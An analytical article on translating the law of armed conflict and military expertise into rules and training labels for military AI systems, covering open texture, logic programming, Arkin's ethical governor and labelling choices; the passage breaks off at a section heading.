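# Translating the law of war and operators' expertise into rules for military AI systems

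## What has to be translated, and why is it hard to write down?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in drone video and to recommend targets, and some weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs all these uses. Its drafters wrote most of it before such software existed, for people who would read an order, look around and decide. To build a system that works within that law, someone has to turn its words into something a computer can process: written conditions, labels on training examples, numerical thresholds or instructions to a language model. They also have to translate the military's own orders and the skills of the people who carry them out.

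A lieutenant can act on the order "engage hostile vehicles in the valley, avoid excessive civilian harm", but a computer attached to a camera receives pixel values, and perhaps a position and speed for each moving object. An engineer can easily replace "valley" with a polygon on a map, and "vehicle" is manageable because software can learn to recognise trucks. "Hostile" is harder, because it may mean that the vehicle belongs to the enemy's forces or that the people in it are about to attack. An enemy military ambulance fits the first meaning, yet the law protects it. A farmer's pickup carrying mortar rounds to the front looks from the air like any other pickup. "Excessive" is harder still, because judging it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

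Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, distinguish AI systems that make factual determinations, such as labelling an object a "truck", from those that make legal ones, such as deciding whether the truck is a lawful target. In both cases, the people using the system still have their own duty to obey the law, so they need some reason to trust its output.

### The duties in the treaty

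The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These states still have obligations under customary law, which grows out of states' general practice. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) has a table of the duties that matter most for autonomous weapons. It lists customary rules beside the treaty articles for distinction, proportionality and precautions, the three duties explained next.

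Distinction, the basic rule in Article 48, is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can therefore be a lawful target while an armoured column is heading for it and become an unlawful one when the column goes another way, even though the bridge itself has not changed. People's status can also change. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 41, a soldier who clearly shows that he means to surrender may no longer be attacked, provided he does nothing hostile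 and does not try to escape.

The Protocol also requires a person to be presumed a civilian when their status is in doubt (Article 50), and it creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship (Article 52). A programmer who wants to apply these presumptions has to decide how much doubt triggers them. Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A single figure would not suit every attack anyway. A headquarters that strikes a preplanned target at a time of its choosing can reasonably reach more certainty than a patrol returning fire in an ambush, and the law requires it to be more certain.

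Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that Articles 51 and 57 call "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. A commander who reasonably expects no civilian harm does not break this rule if ten people die, though he may have failed in his duty to check the target. He does break it if he expects forty deaths from an attack to destroy an empty shed, even if the residents happen to have left. As *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes, the law supplies no ready-made table for the calculation, and experts given the same facts often disagree about the answer.

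Article 57 adds practical precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep incidental civilian harm as low as feasible. They must call off the attack once it is clear that they would be hitting something other than a military objective or causing excessive harm. If the attack may affect civilians, they must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Quéguiner's review of these duties treats feasibility as their limit. Algeria, in a declaration that WIPO reproduces, took "feasible" to depend on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, a unit with a drone overhead must do more to verify a target than a unit without one, because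 it can check more.

A few provisions come close to rules that software could apply, because they define signs it could recognise in an image. Under Article 56, states may mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations with three bright orange circles on the same axis, and under Article 66, the sign for civil defence is a blue triangle on an orange background. An engineer may write "if the sign is present, treat as protected", but the duty to spare a dam applies even when it is unmarked, so it would be a legal mistake to treat a dam as unprotected because it has no sign.

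Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement rather than from the treaty itself. These are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, the law might allow a strike on a radar 150 metres from a school, while the rules of engagement for that operation require a general's approval for any strike within 500 metres of a school. An engineer can easily encode the distance, but the same document will probably also contain phrases such as "hostile intent", which raise the same difficulties as "hostile".

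Orders rest on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose that helps subordinates act sensibly when the plan no longer fits events. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) places it in the first of the six phases into which American and NATO doctrine divide targeting. If the intent is to keep the enemy from crossing a river before Friday, a lieutenant who sees trucks driving away from the river will at least ask whether destroying them serves any purpose. Software given only the instruction "engage hostile vehicles" has no basis for distinguishing those trucks from ones driving toward the river.

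Lawyers assess the resulting decision against that of a hypothetical "reasonable military commander", who judges in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. The phrase appears in neither Article 51 nor Article 57. Vestner calls it a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders and soldiers a significant margin. Commanders can meet it despite honest and reasonable mistakes, but not if they ignored easily available information. Sari and Evans liken launching a strike on a machine's recommendation to flipping a coin if the commander lacks sufficient reassurance that the output met the legal duties.

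### Why a better definition may not help

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect that any definition an engineer is given for a word like "hostile" will be incomplete. The reason is a property he called open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) restate it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed all the chemical tests for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Chemists could tighten their definition by deciding whether to call the metal gold, but another odd case could always turn up.

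Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, the fluctuating use of words such as "heap" or "pink", which more accurate rules can remove. Ben-Yami argues in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) that Waismann wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness, while Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether one is a kind of the other. A practical difference seems to remain either way. People who find "tall" too loose can agree on 1.835 metres because they know where the doubtful cases lie, but they can't write a clause for a case that nobody has imagined.

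The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that every word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded", he wrote, so in the debatable cases logic cannot supply the answer and someone has to take responsibility for a decision.

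In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced the difficulty to two handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they also do not fully know what they want. When a child drives an electric toy car into a park that bans vehicles, the lawmakers find that they have never weighed the child's pleasure against the peace of the other visitors. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language in which its rules are written. The toy car suggests that it does, because even a perfect definition of "vehicle" would not show whether the lawmakers wanted such cars kept out.

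Lon Fuller, Hart's chief opponent on this point, attacked the core as well. Schauer (2008) recounts his example, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Almost the same problem arises in targeting, because many towns have an old tank on a plinth. A detector that labels it "tank" is right, and may have high confidence, but the monument contributes nothing to military action and so fails the first test in Article 52. The mistake is in the specification, where somebody used "tank" as a proxy for "military objective".

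Hart used the word "formalism" for fixing a rule's meaning by a few features of the plain case and then applying it whatever else is true. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* objects that this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Software that runs on fixed conditions works this way by design. Hart accepted that people need some firm rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. Such rules work well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest, as in his example of killing. The ban in Article 40 on ordering that there shall be no survivors is a rule of this kind, since hardly any circumstance could make the order acceptable. Reasonable care is harder to fix in advance because what it requires depends on the circumstances. For example, "stop, look and listen" is good advice at a road crossing, unless the driver has a man bleeding to death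 in the back seat.

Four things can make a phrase in the Protocol hard to encode, and people often confuse them. Some phrases are merely vague. Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town as a single one, but it gives no minimum distance between them. A ministry can set one, such as 200 metres, and the software can apply it. The number may be a poor choice, but the ministry knows that it is setting a threshold.

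Open texture becomes apparent when new kinds of cases arise. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Its drafters knew about bombs and shells, and their definition does not clearly settle whether an operation that wipes a power company's data but breaks nothing physical is an attack. More careful drafting in 1977 could hardly have settled it.

Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify a fact ("over 18"), from standards, which depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". Applying a standard requires judgment even when the facts are known. A commander who knows exactly how many civilians a strike will kill and how many enemy guns it will silence must still judge whether the deaths are excessive in relation to the guns. There are clear cases at both extremes, as Hart said of a "fair rate" for a public utility, and the difficult ones lie between them.

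Negotiators also left some wording open on purpose. Sari and Evans cite the duty to give effective advance warning. The text does not specify which effects on civilians trigger the duty, what makes a warning effective, or which circumstances excuse its absence. They attribute this to the unpredictability of war, not careless drafting, since a fixed procedure would fit some operations and be useless in others. Open wording also lets states sign a text whose meaning they dispute. Algeria's declaration on "feasible" is a small sign of this, because a state has little reason to record its own reading of a word that everyone interprets the same way. A programmer who defines such a term removes discretion that the drafters meant commanders to have, and may also take one state's side in a dispute without knowing it exists.

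All four difficulties can occur in a single phrase, such as "effective advance warning". The phrase is vague, because a warning that comes five minutes before a strike may or may not be early enough. A text message to every telephone in a district is a form of warning the drafters could not have foreseen. Deciding whether it was effective requires an evaluation, which the drafters left to the people on the spot.

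Specialists disagree about what this means for military software. Bruun and colleagues report on a 2022 workshop in Stockholm with 27 legal experts, where one reason participants gave for limiting reliance on autonomous weapons was that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Vestner expects armed forces that use AI to make the law's looser elements more objective over time, since AI needs precise parameters. Both may be right, because a military can encode a judgement that its lawyers think unfit for encoding, and the encoded version can then become established practice.

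### Two ways to build a system, and two ways to use one

The law and the orders already exist in words, but much of what operators know is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can exercise but cannot fully state. Operators are the members of the armed forces who use the system or do the task it is meant to support. An experienced sonar operator may pick out a submarine from the noise of a busy strait and be unable to explain how. If pressed for a rule, he might mention a steady beat and a certain pitch, but a fishing boat can have both. Pressing him further may not bring out what he knows, because drawing out such expertise is a specialized skill.

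People can put law and know-how into software in two ways, by stating rules or by giving examples. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* illustrates the same two methods with a father teaching his son how to behave in church. The father can state a rule, that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. A rule-based system uses the first method. People write conditions, such as "if the object is a truck, and it is inside the polygon, and it carries a mounted gun, then alert the operator", and the software applies them. Anyone can read the conditions and see why the alert came. The weakness, which Hart described, is that the system applies the same conditions to cases their writers did not think of.

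A learned system gets the second kind of lesson. Engineers collect thousands of examples, people label each one ("hostile", "not hostile"), and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. Nobody has to state the rule, which is why the method appeals where knowledge is tacit. But the boy in church has to work out which parts of the performance matter, such as whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under the seat. He can draw on common sense and some idea of what adults care about, while the training procedure has only the examples. If every truck labelled "hostile" was on a dirt track, the dirt track may become part of what the software detects. The labels also record what the labellers thought the word meant, so the labellers now face the problem of defining it. Language models are learned systems too, trained mainly on text. Engineers can instruct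 them in ordinary words, which seems to avoid the translation, but those words have the same open texture as before.

Learned systems usually attach a confidence score to each output. A score of 0.9 is accurate only if about nine in ten outputs with that score turn out right, and testers have to check this by counting, in conditions like those of actual use. Even a good classifier's detections can be mostly wrong when the objects it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross the valley in a week and 20 belong to the enemy. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag 18 enemy vehicles and 49 civilian ones. Only about 27 per cent of the flagged vehicles belong to the enemy. An officer who knew only the 90 per cent figure would badly underestimate the doubt that he must resolve in favour of civilians under Articles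 50 and 52.

How a military uses the software is separate from how engineers built it. A decision-support system provides information or recommendations, and a person decides. Project Maven, an American programme that Vestner describes, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video, and people then decide whether to act on the results. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Bruun and colleagues stress that such a weapon relies on target profiles, which are sets of technical indicators that people choose beforehand for its sensors to match. The people who configure and launch the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when.

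Whether a system counts as a method of attack depends on how its output is used rather than on its code. Sari and Evans think a system that nominates targets could reasonably count as one in its own right if other weapons then attack those targets with no decision in between, but not if the same kind of output goes to a commander who decides whether to attack. Without the commander, the system's recommendation becomes a decision, and the written rules have to cover more because no one is there to notice that, for example, a tank is a monument.

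### What each profession knows

Engineers know what the sensors measure and how often the software makes mistakes. They know, or can find out, how its performance changes when the weather or the enemy's vehicles differ from the training data. A lawyer who reads "identifies hostile vehicles" in a brochure cannot tell that the training data contained no vehicles at night.

Military lawyers advise commanders on operations, and some also carry out the reviews of new weapons that Article 36 requires of states. They know which readings of a term their own state accepts and which questions remain open, and they are used to identifying exactly what a rule is about. Others can easily miss this, as shown by a set of British teaching cards on AI ethics from a toolkit that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to develop. In one card, a commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation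 of an AI system. The data or analysis about civilian movements was flawed, and the strike causes excessive harm. The card calls this a "tragic outcome". Sari and Evans reply that legality does not depend on the outcome, because proportionality concerns what the commander expected. If he relied on the system without understanding its reasons and without considering other information within reach, he broke the law, and it is wrong to call the result a tragedy. They also count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the Ministry of Defence's main guidance on AI. A company that builds from that guidance will learn little about what "feasible" requires of its product.

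Operators know how the task is done in practice. They know, for example, that the video feed drops out behind a certain ridge, that farmers in the valley carry rifles to protect against wolves, and that loudspeaker warnings are useless in a sandstorm. These facts bear directly on the legal question because they determine what is feasible and who looks hostile, but they appear in no treaty and often in no manual. However, operators may not know that the score of 0.9 on their screen has never been checked in that valley, or that the law protects a farmer with a rifle unless he takes a direct part in the fighting.

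## What happens when the law is written as explicit rules?

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting 500 or so rules, written for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. About 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. COHUBICOL's later assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, describes the work as a proof of concept. The Act was well suited to translation because it consists largely of definitions, which no court had yet complicated.

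Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. In Prolog this becomes a conclusion followed by its conditions: the place of birth, the date, and a parent who qualifies on that date. Further rules define when a parent qualifies. To determine whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen, the software works backwards from the conclusion and puts a question on the screen whenever it needs a fact. The user can type "why" to see which rule prompted the question, and "how" to see the reasoning behind the answer.

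The chain of definitions ends in phrases that the Act does not define, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which is to assume that the phrase applies and attach it to the answer as a condition, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated the minister's discretion similarly, adding a rule that applies only if the minister decides that it should. The program thus works through a complicated statute but leaves the contestable part for an official to decide.

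Some statutes depend almost entirely on terms whose application can be disputed. Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, imagines a benefit for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". A program can have the user answer whether Peter's house is hard to heat, but then the user has made the whole legal judgment. In an earlier paper, he and Sergot rejected replacing the phrase with a precise test, such as the size of the heating bill, because a court might well decide otherwise. They also rejected fuzzy logic, which grades a statement's truth between 0 and 1, because nobody could sensibly choose the numbers. They proposed that the program derive the arguments for and against calling the house hard to heat, and that a person choose between them.

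*Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* argues for keeping a person involved because a fully automatic system could defend only the interpretations its programmers anticipated. Programmers would face the problem Hart described for legislators, who cannot foresee every case.

### One duty, encoded

The duty to give effective advance warning, in Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I, has the shape that logic programs handle well, a general rule with an exception:

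```
the warning duty bars attack A
    if A may affect the civilian population
    and not [effective advance warning of A has gone out]
    and not [circumstances do not permit a warning of A]
```

The word "not" needs care because Prolog normally treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it, a method called negation as failure. This works for many exceptions, because an exception that cannot be shown to apply to someone probably does not apply. But it can also reverse a law's meaning. The Nationality Act presumes that an abandoned newborn has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues point out that if the program reads every "not" as a failure to prove, an infant whose parents are unknown loses the presumption meant for such infants. They avoided this problem by having the user supply the negative facts about the parents.

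The warning rule has the same problem. Suppose an officer enters an attack and leaves everything else blank. The program cannot prove that a warning was given or that circumstances prevented one, and both of those blanks keep the duty to warn in place. But it also cannot prove the rule's first condition, that the attack may affect civilians, so the duty disappears. The rule treats missing information about civilians as evidence that there are none, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's presumptions in cases of doubt. A safer version would apply the duty unless someone had positively established that the attack would not affect civilians.

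That repairs the structure, but the program still cannot decide whether any of the conditions holds. An engineer could offer definitions like these, with invented figures:

| Term | Candidate definition | What it wrongly includes | What it wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Any release of a munition | A flare dropped to light a road | A cyber operation that opens a dam's gates |
| May affect the civilian population | A civilian is within 200 metres of the aim point | A family fully shielded by a hill | Hospital patients 5 kilometres away who lose power |
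| Advance | At least 30 minutes before impact | Thirty minutes for a ward that takes three hours to move | Ten minutes for a workshop beside an open street |
| Effective, measured by delivery | A text message reaches 80 per cent of telephones | A message in a language residents cannot read | Loudspeakers in a village without telephones |
| Effective, measured by result | The street is empty at the time of the strike | A street that emptied because of a market elsewhere | A clear, timely warning that residents chose to ignore |
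| Circumstances do not permit | The planner has ticked "surprise required" | A strike on a fixed bunker whose occupants cannot leave | A patrol under fire with no way to reach residents |
| Circumstances do not permit | Friendly troops are under fire | A siege in which the attacker has hours to spare | A mobile rocket launcher that would drive away |

A lawyer may dispute some of these entries, most obviously the hospital, because the treaty doesn't specify which effects count. Combining definitions helps a little. The engineer can require both 30 minutes and a message in the local language, but then someone has to know which language people in that street read. Thirty minutes is also still too short for the ward, which needs three hours.

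Suppose a workshop is to be struck at 14:00, and a text message is sent at 13:20 to 400 telephones, of which 340 receive it. The warning came 40 minutes before the strike and reached 85 per cent of the telephones, which meets the table's definitions, so the program reports that the duty is met. A program that followed the example of Peter's good character would instead give a qualified answer: the duty does not bar the strike if a text message 40 minutes ahead was effective here. I expect a military lawyer would prefer the qualified answer, since it shows exactly what remains to be judged. But that answer is of no use if the weapon has already left the aircraft and nobody is there to read it.

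### Obligations, exceptions and priorities

The Nationality Act mostly defines a status, while the law of armed conflict mostly tells people what they must, may and must not do. Deontic logic adds symbols for this, with O(p) meaning that p is obligatory, F(p) that it is forbidden and P(p) that it is permitted. Forbidding an act is the same as requiring its omission, so F(p) equals O(not p), and an act is permitted when its omission is not obligatory. The standard system assumes that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which rules out contradictory duties.

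A program needs these symbols because people sometimes break rules. "O(warn)", the duty to warn civilians, can be true even when no warning went out, and the two together describe a violation. If the program recorded the duty as a plain fact, "attackers warn civilians", it would contain a contradiction as soon as it also recorded a failure to warn.

Violations also cause the standard system's best-known difficulty, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. In a military version, orders forbid a unit from attacking a village. It ought to be that if the unit does not attack, it does not send a warning, since a false alarm would cause panic. If the unit does attack, it must warn. The unit attacks. The first two statements give O(not warn), the last two give O(warn), and the system does not allow both. Logicians have proposed several repairs, most of which separate what is ideal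 from what is required once the ideal can no longer be met. The difficulty matters in practice because much of the law of armed conflict governs conduct after something has already gone wrong.

Robert Kowalski, who worked on the nationality program, suggested a simpler method in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He argued that many negative sentences in legislation, including prohibitions, can work as integrity constraints, which are conditions that a set of data must never violate, such as a rule that no two people in a database can have the same passport number. The system rejects any proposed strike that violates a constraint. The constraint alone doesn't specify what the unit owes the village if the strike happens anyway.

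Exceptions require defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. For example, a program might have three rules: a unit may attack an enemy military vehicle; it may not attack an ambulance; it may attack an ambulance that is being used to harm the unit and has ignored a due warning. Given only "enemy military vehicle", the program concludes that an attack is permitted. If "ambulance" is added, it withdraws that conclusion. If the harmful use and the ignored warning are also added, it again concludes that an attack is permitted. In ordinary logic, extra facts never remove a conclusion, so the program needs what logicians call nonmonotonic reasoning.

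Someone also has to decide which rule is stronger when two conflict. Bench-Capon lists three principles that Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, used for conflicts between statutes: prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. A computer can easily apply each principle, but the principles can conflict with each other, as when a local by-law is more specific than a national statute but has less authority. Prakken at first always preferred the most specific argument, and later accepted that the choice of principle was itself open to argument.

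Rules of engagement are usually newer and more specific than the treaty but have less authority, so the principles for deciding which rule prevails would often conflict. If the more specific rule always prevailed, a commander's order could override a treaty prohibition. A military would do better to allow an attack only when both the treaty and the rules of engagement permit it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

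The best-known design for applying such rules to a weapon is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He named it after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

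When the robot's control software proposes to use lethal force, the governor receives the proposal and a description of the situation, including the type of target, its location and what is nearby. It compares these with stored constraints, which are prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict and obligations drawn from the mission's rules of engagement. The governor blocks the action unless it violates no prohibition and an obligation calls for force.

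If a proposed strike passes the earlier checks, the software calculates collateral damage. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to its surroundings. More harm is acceptable when the target has greater military importance. If no combination qualifies, the governor blocks the strike. This reduces the proportionality judgement to comparing the expected harm with a preset limit. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers later tried to model that judgement in more detail.

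Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, based on a reported 2006 incident in Afghanistan, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because of the location. In another scenario, it permitted a strike and selected a weapon and release position that limited the damage nearby.

These runs showed that the software could apply its constraints to a described scene. The simulation supplied that description, with the fighters already identified as enemy fighters and the cemetery as a cemetery. A real aircraft would have to work out both from its sensors, and would also have to notice if some of the mourners were civilians or if a fighter was trying to surrender. If the aircraft got any of this wrong, the governor could not correct the mistake, because it applies its constraints to the facts it is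 given.

According to Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, Arkin argued that such machines would be worth having if they obeyed the law more often than soldiers do, even if they were not perfect. Arkin cited a United States Army survey in which soldiers returning from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes to the abuse of civilians. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it might carry better sensors and could be exposed to more risk. Schieman, who teaches at the United States Military Academy, calls this about as good a moral reason as one could find for adopting such weapons. But he doubts that the engineering is as close as it sounds, and points out that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it required of them.

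### Three demands of following a rule

Schieman argues that following the law makes three demands on a machine. One of them, heterogeneity, comes from the variety of legal rules. A computer command specifies an exact condition and response, whereas "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without specifying any. Laws range between these extremes. Some also require an act, while others only allow it. A soldier understands the difference between an order and a permission without being able to define it, but a programmer has to represent it explicitly.

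Semantic variation comes from the meanings of words. Schieman's example is Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and permissive if it is low, so its strictness depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". The word "effective" causes the same kind of variation in the warning table.

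Global reasoning is needed because rules rarely apply one at a time. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as banning assassination in wartime, which nobody could infer from the sentence alone. Schieman also describes counter-insurgency campaigns in which rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be evacuating the wounded. The vehicles lacked the protective emblem, and the enemy had used such vehicles to recover weapons. Yet the emblem exists to protect the wounded, and these vehicles may have been carrying them. The texts of the emblem rule and the rules of engagement do not settle how to reconcile that purpose with the permission to fire.

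Schieman takes seriously the objection that a weapon only has to comply with the law, whether or not it follows any rule. A learned system might behave lawfully without containing any explicit legal rules. He answers that the system would have learned something resembling the ban on attacking civilians, perhaps with unstated exceptions, and that nobody could be sure which version it had learned. He adds that such systems cope poorly with cases unlike their training data, an empirical claim from early 2024 that testers would have to check against each new system.

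Schieman's philosophical argument draws on Paul Boghossian's account of rule-following, in which an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and that acceptance explains its action. By that test, Prolog does not follow the Nationality Act either, because it derives conclusions from sentences it neither accepts nor rejects. Schieman's case for explicit rules therefore seems strongest as an argument that they can be checked. A reviewer can read a written ban and see whether it has exceptions, which is useful even if the machine understands nothing.

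### Mission orders as executable clauses

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a much larger structure of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Most of it concerns commercial AI agents and who is liable for them, but it includes a scheme for defence. The armed force registers each autonomous system and ties it to a legally responsible person. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual format for orders and pairs paragraphs with programmable clauses, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. The clauses take effect when an officer gives approval.

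A component called the legal interlock checks each proposed act against the clauses before it happens. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to the system that keeps the live legal record. A machine-learning component may make the result stricter but can never turn a denial into permission. For chosen classes of engagement, the plan can require separate approvals from, for example, a commander and a legal officer.

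Blycha and colleagues' worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone flying in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. A chip inside the aircraft runs four clauses and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, whether or not the link is working. The control system runs two more and applies them to the drone's records when the drone reconnects. The drone's authority ends at limits set in the plan, even if a recall order doesn't get through. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one.

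The clauses also leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Software that interprets text may inform those judgements but may not make them. The clauses can restrict a weapon to an area, a period and a class of target, but something else must recognise whether an object belongs to that class. The scheme rejects targeting data if its origin or integrity fails verification. This check would catch a forged image, but it would not catch a genuine image of a tank displayed as a monument.

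No part of the defence scheme has published test results. Blycha and colleagues report that a version of the architecture is running in simulation at a supercomputing facility, to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without it, but they have no results yet. They describe their statements that the design prevents certain failures as design claims, which need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. They have not yet reported how much delay the interlock adds or specified how it should behave when it cannot reach the control system. That behaviour matters for a weapon because, without a connection, the interlock cannot escalate a doubtful case to anyone.

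The nearest evidence they cite is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around four language models that answered public-sector questions in South Australia and Victoria. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. That supports keeping rules outside the model, but it is weak evidence about weapons because the researchers limited their recommendations to single-turn advice and excluded systems that act with high autonomy.

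### Reading and amending the rules

The clearest benefit of explicit rules is that people can inspect them before anyone relies on them. A lawyer who cannot program could read the four-line warning rule and, once told how "not" works, see that missing data removes the duty. Finding the same fault in a learned system would take a well-chosen test. Writing rules out can also expose gaps in the law. Sergot and colleagues noticed that an abandoned child might be a citizen until someone identified two foreign parents, and that the Act made no provision for withdrawing the citizenship. Before issuing rules of engagement, a headquarters could run the draft against fifty invented incidents and look for contradictory answers.

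A rule is easy to amend when it already contains the right concepts. A general who wants to widen the zone around schools from 500 metres to 800 changes one number. Sergot and colleagues had to change every rule that mentioned parents when they reached a later section of the Act. It allowed children to become legitimate when their parents married, so whether a man counted as someone's father could depend on the date. Once the program had hundreds of rules, they found that the ease of a change was "largely a matter of luck". An engineer who records that a bridge is a military objective, but not when, will face the same problem later.

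Because the law changes, investigators may need to know which rule applied on the day of an attack and which version the software was using. Blycha and colleagues make this point about civilian projects that publish legislation as code. Most of those projects are still pilots, and they mainly cover matters such as tax and eligibility for benefits, where the law already specifies which facts to look for.

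*The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues) suggests measuring how much open texture a legal text contains to help decide whether encoding it is feasible. A military could sort its rules this way even without a formal measure. Distances, time limits, expiry dates and protective signs are reasonable candidates for code. For the duty to warn, software can check the time and the delivery log, and it can stop a strike when nobody has recorded a decision. It can't judge whether the warning was effective for the particular people at risk, so it has to refer that question to a person. Software that drafts the rules automatically would have the same limitation.

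## Can a system learn legal categories from past cases?

A written rule about fighters is useful only once something has established that the person in an image is a fighter. In practice, a learned system is likely to do this. Such a system takes its categories from labelled cases, which doesn't avoid the problem of open texture, even though nobody has to define "fighter". The people who prepare the cases still answer the legal questions, and they may not notice that the questions are legal.

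### Where the law enters the training process

Suppose a team wants software that marks fighters in drone video, in a conflict where the enemy wears no uniform.

| Step | What the team decides | Legal question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Whether the software may use clothing, weapons, movement, phone records or location | Which facts are evidence that an attacker may target someone? |
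| Writing the labelling guide | Whether an armed group's cook is a fighter | Who belongs to the enemy's forces? |
| Labelling | What to record when labellers disagree | How much doubt makes a person a civilian? |
| Training | How heavily to penalise each kind of error | How much worse is it to attack a civilian than to spare a fighter? |
| Setting the threshold | The score at which the software raises a flag | How certain must an attacker be? |

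Whether an attacker may target an armed group's cook is legally disputed. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, report that many states and commentators, themselves included, think an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks this is true only of members with a "continuous combat function", which a cook lacks. Instructing labellers to mark every member as a fighter adopts the first view, and an officer who later sees the word "fighter" on a screen has no way of knowing that.

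Labellers often disagree, and development teams commonly use the majority's answer. If two out of three labellers call a man a fighter, the team records him as a fighter, just as it would if all three had agreed. Article 50 arguably requires treating him as a civilian, since the disagreement is itself a sign of doubt. The team could instead record "civilian" whenever any labeller disagrees, which would make the system noticeably more cautious.

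The label "military objective" raises a further problem for objects that become targets through their use. In February 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented 15 experts with hypothetical cases, including a weapon that recognises arms depots and one that recognises temporary command centres. According to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the experts saw greater danger in the second case, because a command centre's status depends on what people do in and around it. Software trained on unrepresentative data might classify local religious practices as enemy activity, and even a correct label stops being accurate once the command centre moves out.

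### Labels without a known truth

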